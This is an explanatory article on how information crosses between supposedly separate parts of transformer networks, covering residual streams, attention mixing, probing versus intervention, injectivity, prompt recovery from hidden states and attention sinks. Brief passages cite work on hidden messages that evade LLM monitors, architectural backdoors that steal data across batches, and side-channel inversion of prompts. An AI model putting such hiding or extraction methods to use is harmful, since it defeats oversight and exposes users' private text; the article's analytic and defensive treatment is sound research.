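# Information leakage between supposedly separate components of neural networks

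## The parts of a neural network and what counts as leakage between them

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers and researchers rarely treat a network as a single block. They speak of the slot that holds a given word, the module that one team trained for one job, or the request that one customer sent to a shared server, and they often assume that each of these holds only its own information. Leakage is information about one part that sits in another part, or affects it, when the designer or the analyst assumed that other part to be free of it. (The recovery of training data from a finished model also goes by the name of leakage, but it is a different problem: it concerns what a model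 memorised, while this one concerns what crosses between parts as a network runs.)

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer for text cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position in the sequence. Every position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that the network looks up for that token. An image model does much the same with small patches of the picture. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

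A layer has two stages. First, a set of attention heads moves information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the query at *i* and computes its match with the key at each position *j*, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and, after one more matrix, adds the result to the stream at *i*. In the second stage a feed-forward layer, a small network in its own right, transforms the vector at each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two stages in a form close to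 this:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{\,l,h}\,W_{OV}^{\,l,h}\,x_j^{\,l-1}$$

$$x_i^{\,l} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\,l}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer *l* at position *i*, $a_{ij}^{\,l,h}$ is the softmax weight that head *h* gives to position *j*, and $W_{OV}^{\,l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The formula omits the rescaling that real models apply to the vector at each position separately before each stage.

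Information passes from one position to another only through the double sum. Its limit, *j* ≤ *i*, is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Because later tokens cannot alter the vectors at earlier positions, a server can compute each token's key and value once and cache them while the model writes the rest of the text.

Every step is an addition, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every head and feed-forward layer so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The sum doesn't show where each term came from. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. They also believe that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for other tokens, which is one reason they avoid the older name for these vectors, "embeddings", since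 it suggests that each vector stands for its own token.

Attention heads seem easier to keep separate. Those in the same layer run in parallel, and each works with a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to slices that don't overlap. But they share the stream's limited dimensions with many other components. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer transformer has about 100 times as many feed-forward neurons as the stream has dimensions.

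Some current models depart from this textbook picture in ways that matter for drawing boundaries. DeepSeek (2026), in the report on its DeepSeek-V4 models, widens the residual stream into several parallel streams per position:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The matrix *A* combines the streams into one input for the layer *F*, *C* distributes the layer's output over them, and *B* mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek constrains *B* so that each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. This mixing stays within a position, but it means that the parallel streams are not isolated from each other. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models increasingly use such designs. They also find that a version without *B*, in which the updates add up again, performs about as well as the constrained one. DeepSeek-V4 compresses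 the cache too, by merging entries along the sequence. Outside a small window of recent tokens, a cache entry in such a model no longer belongs to a single position.

### Three grounds for calling parts separate

How surprising a leak is depends on why anybody thought the parts were separate in the first place.

Some components are separate because the architecture has no connection between them. The causal mask gives later positions an attention weight of exactly zero, and a feed-forward layer has no input from neighbouring positions. This separation holds whatever the network's parameters are, so training cannot undo it.

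In other cases the separation was a goal of training. A designer might train one module to output whether a bird has a red beak, and a second module to name the species from that output. The first module's output can satisfy the training objective while also encoding something about the bird's wings. Nothing keeps this extra information out unless the objective penalises it, and the only way to find out whether it is there is to measure it.

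Often the separation exists only in an analyst's label, and no one designed or trained the network to enforce it. For example, an analyst might call the vector at the fifth position "the representation of *Paris*" because *Paris* is the fifth token, or name a head after the pattern in its attention weights. The layer update shows that heads carry content across positions, so a crossing here is part of the network's normal operation, and the error is in the description. The leakage can still be just as harmful if a monitor (a person, model or classifier that watches part of a system for unwanted behaviour) relies on the label.

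### Information that is present, usable or used

The weakest form of leakage is mere presence. Let *X* be the vector in one part and *Y* a property of another part. Their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of *Y*, the uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. This is a very low bar for a transformer. Softmax weights are never exactly zero at permitted positions, so in exact arithmetic a faint trace of almost every earlier token reaches every later position. A measure that registers all of these traces cannot sort the harmless ones from the rest.

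Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difficulty with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A real observer learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of readers 𝒱, meaning a set of prediction rules that an observer is able to apply:

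$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first line is the average penalty of the best reader in the class, where the penalty is large if the reader gave the true answer a low probability. The second line subtracts the penalty with the vector from the penalty without it (∅). The difference, called 𝒱-information, is how much readers in that class gain from seeing *X*. If the class contains every possible reader, 𝒱-information equals ordinary mutual information.

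Two properties of 𝒱-information bear on leakage. First, processing can increase it, whereas processing cannot increase mutual information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the message readable. A network layer can do the same, so 𝒱-information may be low at layer 10 and higher at layer 11. Second, 𝒱-information depends on the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a French text, which is useless to readers who know only English. It bases its measure of hidden messages, the steganographic gap, on the difference in usable information between two readers who differ in this way. 𝒱-information is also easier to estimate in practice. Mutual information between long vectors is notoriously hard to estimate from samples, whereas for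 simple classes of readers Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for 𝒱-information that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

Researchers usually measure usable information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors and then scored on fresh examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and more elaborate probes add hidden layers. A high score is evidence that the vector contains information from which a probe of that type can predict the property. Barez and colleagues list several limits of this evidence. The probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from more basic information in the vector. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned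 labels and subtract that score from the real one. If the difference is small, the real score reflects the probe's capacity more than the vector's content.

Low scores are also risky to interpret, because a different probe might have succeeded. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers commonly take a poor score to mean that the property is absent, and Barez and colleagues count that inference among the improper uses of probing.

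Whether the network uses the information is a separate matter, which takes an intervention to settle. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output moves towards that of the first input, the output depends on something in the copied value. A second method erases the information. Given the direction *w* that a linear probe relies on, it replaces the vector *h* with

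$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which removes that direction and leaves the rest alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two positions and one head. The first token is *key* or *keys* with equal probability, and the second is always *here*. The network has to choose between *is* and *are* as the next word. Each vector has three entries: the token's grammatical number, an empty slot, and a marker for the word *here*. If *s* is +1 for *keys* and −1 for *key*, the two positions start as (*s*, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

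At position 2, the head computes a score of 1.1 for the first token and 0 for the second. Since *e*^1.1 is about 3, softmax gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The head's matrix copies the first entry of a vector into the second slot, so position 2 receives 0.75 × (0, *s*, 0) from the first token and 0.25 × (0, 0, 0) from itself. Its new vector is (0, 0.75, 1) after *keys* and (0, −0.75, 1) after *key*. A probe at position 2 can use the sign of the middle entry to identify the grammatical number of token 1 correctly every time. The usable information for linear readers is therefore one bit, the maximum.

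We have not yet specified how the network computes its output. Suppose one version computes its preference for *are* over *is* as twice the middle entry, and another as twice the last entry. The preference is then ±1.5 in the first version and always 2 in the second. Softmax turns these preferences into the probabilities below.

| | Output depends on the middle entry | Output depends on the last entry |
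|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe at position 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of *are* after *keys here* | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Probability of *are* after *key here* | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| After *keys here*, middle entry patched in from *key here* | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| After *keys here*, middle entry erased | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The vectors are identical in both versions, so no probe at position 2 could tell the versions apart. Only the interventions distinguish a network that uses the copied number from one that doesn't. An analyst who took position 2 to be a record of the word *here* would be wrong about both networks but would mispredict the behaviour of only one.

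A small change prevents the probe from detecting the same information. Let the second token be *here* or *there* at random, with *t* = +1 or −1 in the last entry, and let a feed-forward layer replace the middle entry with the product *st*. The vector is now (0, *st*, *t*). Multiplying the last two entries returns *s*, so the full bit is still present. But neither entry alone gives any information about *s*, the best linear reader ignores the vector, and the usable information for linear readers is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. A later feed-forward layer can do the multiplication, so the network could still use information that a linear probe fails to detect.

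### Present and used in real networks

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a 12-layer image transformer fine-tuned to count simple shapes. In the final layers, a linear probe on the vector for a patch containing an object could read the number of objects in the whole picture with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors between pictures no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but moving an object's vector from a two-object picture to the same object in a one-object picture changed the answer from one to two. With more objects, the swaps moved the answer towards the full count but did not reliably restore it, so the middle-layer vectors seem to hold an imprecise signal of the count rather than an exact number. The pictures were synthetic and the swaps covered only 20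 pairs of them, but the results are enough to show that a probe can mislead in either direction about which vectors affect the answer.

Language models show the same gap, though less clearly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and breaks the model's internal vectors into many simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps recovered a concept's category in all four models tested, with accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions these maps identified only weakly controlled the model's word predictions.

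Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that erasing information may leave the output unchanged even if the network uses that information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues describe later components that compensate for one a researcher has knocked out, and they caution that crude replacements, such as zeros or noise, can push a network into states it never enters in normal operation. If the output changes when a component's values are replaced with its values from another ordinary input, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that the network uses them, while an unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

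### Non-interference

The strict opposite of leakage is non-interference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in computer security in 1982. One party's output must not change when another party's input changes. For parties A and B, with inputs *a* and *b*, it requires that

$$f_A(a,b) = f_A(a,b')\quad\text{for all } a,\ b,\ b'.$$

The small network above satisfies this property in one direction. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its vector after the head runs is (*s*, *s*, 0), whether the second token is *here* or *there*. The property fails in the other direction, since the vector at position 2 changes with *s*.

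A probe can appear to find leakage from one part of a network into another even when the network blocks it. Suppose that in ordinary text *here* follows *keys* 80% of the time and *there* follows *key* 80% of the time. A probe at position 1 would then use this correlation to guess the second token with 80% accuracy, even though the causal mask blocks every path from that token to position 1. To test for actual leakage, a researcher has to vary one part's input while holding the other's fixed, or at least draw the two inputs independently.

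A single pair of runs in which A's output differs disproves non-interference, but no number of matching pairs proves it for untested inputs. A proof has to come from the structure of the computation. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of proof for users whose requests share a batch. It uses a batch isolation checker that traces which user's input can reach which output through the graph of operations. The proof does not cover side channels such as timing.

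## How attention mixes information across token positions

The vector at each position starts out representing one token, and attention at every layer mixes in information from other positions. Estimates of how much of the original token remains depend heavily on the measure used, which is the main reason some well-known results look contradictory.

### One token's share, layer by layer

Suppose the attention heads at one position give that position an average weight of 0.1, so nine tenths of their output comes from other positions. Suppose also that this output makes up a third of the position's new vector. The other two thirds is the old vector, which the residual connection carries past the layer unchanged. The position then keeps 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.1) = 70% of its own content. If every layer does the same, about 3% is left after ten layers (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

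This calculation ignores content that one position passes to another and gets back in a later layer. Without a causal mask, this return flow makes the true share somewhat higher. With a causal mask, there is no return flow because information moves only to later positions, and the first token keeps 100% of its own content at every depth.

Without the residual connection, the position would keep only the 10% that its heads fetch from itself, and after three layers almost nothing would be left. With it, the loss can stop altogether if the attention output shrinks relative to the stream as depth increases. The last column below assumes that the attention output's share of the new vector halves at each layer.

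| Layers | No residual connection | Attention adds a third at every layer | Attention's share halves at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 34% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | practically zero | 3% | 51% |

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, turn this bookkeeping into a theory. They write layer *t* as

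$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t)})\rVert}{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t)})\rVert}$$

where *I* leaves every position as it is, *A* holds the attention weights averaged over heads and inputs, and λ is the attention output's share of the total. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the influence of every input token on every final position. Wu and colleagues had proved in 2025 that without residual connections this influence collapses onto the first token as layers accumulate, because the mask lets influence move only towards earlier positions and the first position has nowhere earlier to send it. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that with residual connections the outcome depends on the sum of the λ values. If the sum stays finite, as in the last column of the table, every position keeps a positive share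 of its own content however deep the network is. If the sum grows without limit, the collapse happens after all.

Real networks have finite depth and lie in between. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in five models from the Falcon, MPT and BLOOM families, with 7 to 176 billion parameters, and found that it fell with depth in most of them. From these values they predicted a U-shaped pattern of influence on the last position, with early and recent tokens having the most influence and middle tokens the least. In BLOOM-176B, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the influence they measured from gradients, compared with −0.57 for a prediction that left out the residual connections. The theory omits feed-forward layers and normalisation, and these tests cover only models that handle position by penalising distant tokens, not the rotary encoding common in newer models.

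A token's original vector stays in the residual stream even when its share of the total is small, unless a later layer cancels it. The share falls mainly because everything else grows. In GPT-2 Medium, the token's embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23 (*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, 2026). But the two parts point in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity about −0.35), which suggests that the later layers overwrite some of the token's identity.

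### What researchers measured in BERT

Attention weights are a poor measure of how much information mixes across positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early language model without a causal mask. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which in BERT have 64 dimensions. In a sequence much longer than 64 tokens, these vectors cannot all be linearly independent, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. In a deep layer, each position also holds a mixture of information from different tokens, so a weight of 0.4 on position 7 applies to that mixture rather than to the original word alone.

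Their alternative measures sensitivity. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of token *i*, and $e_j^{\,l}$ the vector at position *j* after layer *l*. The contribution of token *i* to position *j* is

$$c_{i,j}^{\,l}=\frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

The numerator measures how far the vector at *j* moves when token *i*'s input changes very slightly. Dividing by the total over all tokens makes the contributions add up to one.

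After BERT's first layer, the median contribution of a token to its own vector was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last of the twelve layers. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so the final figure was still about six times the 1.7% that an even split would have given each token. A token was always the largest single contributor to its own vector in the first three layers, and it was still the largest at about 70% of positions in the last two. Most of the context came from nearby tokens. Immediate neighbours contributed more than distant tokens at every depth, although the distant tokens' share grew in the later layers. The architecture doesn't require nearby tokens to contribute more, so BERT must have learned this pattern from text.

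Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the token in the input sequence whose embedding was nearest to the result. In the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time. That is compatible with a contribution of 10.7%, because choosing one token out of 58 takes less than six bits, which a vector with hundreds of entries can hold in a small part of its variation. The test would have been harder with the whole vocabulary as candidates.

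Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, but replacing one word with another is a large change. Later methods try to get closer to what a layer does. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) tracks tokens' contributions layer by layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) intervenes by setting one token's value vector to zero and records how much the layer's output changes at every other position. Because this second method compares complete layer outputs, it includes the effects of the residual connection and the feed-forward layer.

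### Current decoder models

Most language models today use a causal mask and predict the next token, so the vector at each position must carry both the information needed for that prediction and context for later positions.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked up the vocabulary entries closest to each intermediate vector to find where the vectors shift from representing their own token to predicting the next one. In one passage run through Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, the closest entries were mostly the vectors' own tokens up to layer 6. For much of the middle of the network the closest entries weren't meaningful, and from layer 21 they were the next token or something similar. Over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences the shift came at around layer 17, and Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift. So in the last layers of such a model,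 the vector at the position of *musical* is closer to a guess about the next word than to *musical* itself.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures how much of the variation between vectors can be predicted from the identity of the word alone. At the deepest layer of six models from the Pythia and BabyLM families, the share ranged from 19% to 38%, and within each family it was lower for larger models. Most of the remaining variation came from context. These figures and BERT's 10.7% all put the token's own part well below half. They are not otherwise comparable, because the Pythia and BabyLM figures measure differences between vectors across many texts, while BERT's measures the sensitivity of a single vector.

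Some of the information a position takes in from its neighbours is used by other components. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, analysed models with a state part, which stores context, and a separate prediction part. Certain heads in the state part copy the previous token into each position, and heads in the prediction part then match against that copy. Disabling the copying heads damaged the retrieval of earlier text more than it damaged other predictions.

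The effect of earlier text on a transformer's internal vectors fades with distance. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran models on two different prompts followed by the same human-written continuation and compared the vectors along the continuation, where any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after *t* tokens, with α between 0.55 and 0.7. Making the continuation ten times as long therefore leaves roughly a fifth to a quarter of the difference. The variation caused by different continuations stays about the same size, so the prompt accounts for a shrinking share of the total variation.

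A trace of the prompt can reach a later position by two routes. The position may attend to the prompt directly, or it may attend to continuation tokens that have already absorbed information from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. The direct route weakens as the text grows, because the fixed prompt makes up a smaller fraction of it. Training also weakened the relay route, within about the first billion tokens, and trained networks lost the trace faster than untrained ones with the same architecture. Trained networks therefore learn to suppress indirect mixing, so it does not simply build up with depth and length.

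### The injectivity theorem

None of these measurements settles whether mixing destroys information. Averaging often does: if two numbers average 5, they could be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in an idealised transformer language model this kind of loss almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Let $\mathbf r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt *s*, in a model with weights θ after *T* steps of training. The theorem is that, with probability one over the random starting weights,

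$$s\neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf r(s;\theta_T)\neq \mathbf r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. The exponential function, softmax, the usual form of layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and so are combinations of them. The squared distance between any two prompts' last vectors is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding, for any two different prompts, one choice of weights that separates them. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights pass that token's embedding straight through.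 Otherwise, one head attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies it to the last position.

Engineers draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so the probability of landing in a set with zero volume is zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the exceptional sets for all pairs of prompts still have zero volume when combined.

Training by gradient descent for any finite number of steps has probability zero of moving the weights onto the exceptional set. One step moves them from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is also real-analytic and that it is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set without volume, so the weights still have a continuous distribution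 after the step. The same argument applies to each later step, for any choice of training batches. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from these vectors to the model's output probabilities, under the same assumptions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about five billion in total. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a second test, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest to others and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting vectors per model and again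 found no collisions.

The second test is less demanding than its size suggests. Each comparison used two continuations of the same prompt that differed only in their final token, which enters the last position's residual stream directly. The test shows that similar final tokens stay distinct, but it provides little evidence about whether a word 5,000 tokens back leaves a distinguishable trace.

### Recovering the prompt

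If every prompt has its own vector, the vector determines the prompt, but the prompt still has to be found. SipIt, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues used to demonstrate exact recovery, uses the vectors at all positions of one layer, not only the last one. It starts at position 1, where the vector depends only on the first token, and tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces that vector. With the first token known, it does the same at position 2, and so on. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of size |𝒱|, it takes at most *T* × |𝒱| trials, and far fewer in practice because gradients guide the search.

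On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used GPT-2 to test a variant of SipIt that chooses a token only at the end of each search. It recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates it checked. Common function words caused most of the failures, because their embeddings lie close to many others.

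These results matter for anyone who stores or transmits a model's internal vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such data deserves the same legal protection as the text itself. The results are weaker evidence about mixing than they appear, because at each step the algorithm already has all the earlier tokens and only has to identify the current one. Its success shows that a vector identifies its own token once the context is known, but not that anyone can read the whole context out of a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work.

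Attempts to recover text from a single vector have so far been approximate or have relied on a list of candidates. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trained a decoder on 2.68 million examples to reconstruct a prompt's meaning, though not its exact wording, from one vector of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) gave an attacker one noisy vector from the middle of Mistral-7B and a list of 500 text fragments. Even with enough ordinary noise to wreck the model's predictions, the attacker picked the right fragment 93% to 95% of the time.

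Bell's work also bears on whether the model uses this information. In ten models, he identified the 128 directions in which a small change to the vector most alters the prediction. These directions contained about as much of the difference between texts as 128 random directions would. The information that identifies a prompt is therefore spread across the vector, not concentrated in the directions that most affect the prediction.

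### Finite precision and collapse

The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but not by how much, and it applies to exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that floating-point weights lie on a finite grid, where the argument about sets without volume no longer works. The proof also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover networks with the ReLU activation function either, since ReLU has a kink at zero.

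Exact injectivity must fail for long prompts. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so a search through ordinary text would not find them.

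Von Strauss proves that rounding cannot merge two vectors in a set if it moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, he found no collisions at the model's normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. This is consistent with SipIt's success on 4-bit models, because only the weights of those models were coarsely rounded, not the vectors computed from them.

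*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that are harder to tell apart than natural prompts. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a string of ones computes their average, which is the same for fifty ones as for fifty-one. Information about position can distinguish the two strings, but the separation shrinks if that information fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the last vector of a sequence and the last vector of the same sequence with its final token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, which they call representational collapse. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the two vectors was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. More varied digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task a comma after every third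 digit kept the vectors apart.

This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, since two vectors can be extremely close without being equal. In practice, though, the model cannot respond reliably to a difference smaller than the rounding error. Rounding can change the output even for ordinary prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the model's top choice for about 10% of prompts at the final step, mostly where the leading candidates were nearly tied.

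Other work also points to limited capacity. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of the vectors in Llama 3.2-1B and found that it rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, after more tokens in deep layers than in shallow ones. The paper interprets this as a fixed bandwidth per layer, beyond which the layer discards or distorts information about tokens. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) found that the representations of similar tokens often overlap in the deeper layers of LLaMA-type models. Neither result proves that the information is gone, since a more sensitive reader might still extract it, but both suggest that a realistic reader can use much less of it than the theorem alone would imply.

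### What "this vector is about this token" can mean

The phrase is always true as a statement about location. The vector at position 5 stays in the slot that started with token 5 through every layer. But we can't infer from this what the vector contains.

More often, people mean that the token can be recovered from the vector. With a suitable probe, it usually can be, even in deep layers. But it may also be possible to recover the previous token from the same vector, or to identify which of 500 texts the model was processing. So if a probe can predict a word's part of speech from the vector at that word's position, the information doesn't necessarily come from the word itself. Brunner and colleagues list several studies that assumed it did.

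The claim that the token accounts for most of the vector is much stronger. It may hold in the earliest layers of some models, but by the gradient measure it was already false in BERT after the first layer. In the last layers of current decoder models, the vector resembles the next token more than its own.

The strongest claim is that the vector at a position depends only on the token there. In a causal model, this is true at the first position, and at every position before the first attention layer, but there is no general reason to expect it elsewhere. Suppose an engineer wants to remove a password from a model's cache and deletes the stored entries at the password's positions. The model computed the entries at later positions after attending to the password, so they may still depend on it. To be sure that the password has no further influence, the engineer has to recompute the entries at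 every later position.

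## Attention sinks and what passes through them

Attention weights are a poor measure of mixing partly because models often direct most of their attention to positions that contain little useful information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt run through Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first position. That position usually holds a start token, a marker that is the same in every input. Positions that draw a large share of attention regardless of the text are called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also lists punctuation and other separators as sinks in text models, and patches of plain background as sinks in image models.

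### Why a head needs a harmless target

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and the text has none. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would write an average of the earlier text into the residual stream. It would add less irrelevant information if it put nearly all the weight on one position whose value vector is close to zero.

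Suppose 1,000 ordinary positions each have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 9.9. Since *e*^9.9 is about 20,000, the sink takes 95% of the weight, and the head writes only a twentieth of the average it would write without the sink. If an apostrophe then appears with a score of 15, it takes 99% of the weight, and the head writes mostly the apostrophe's value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. The start token has the shortest value vector in the sequence, and the apostrophe has the longest.

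Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink can switch a head off only if its own value is small. If the head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the sequence. Language models fit this description. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has much shorter keys and values than other tokens. Its key attracts attention anyway, because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The effect is like adding a fixed bonus to one position's score.

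### The large activations behind a sink

The sink's keys and values are short, but its vector in the residual stream is very long. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the start token's vector in Llama-3.2-3B. Its length grew from 1.1 at the input to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the typical length at other positions, and stayed near 594 through layer 20. Most of that length comes from a few entries, which researchers call massive activations.

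Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the huge entries in the first token's vector to one layer in each model they studied, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as large as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation step before the feed-forward layer emphasises a few of the vector's entries, and the feed-forward layer then makes them hundreds of times larger. The residual connection carries the result to later layers, and the attention sink appears in the next one. Before attention, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which removes the extra size but keeps the direction. The few huge entries almost entirely determine that direction, so the sink's key barely changes from one text to the next.

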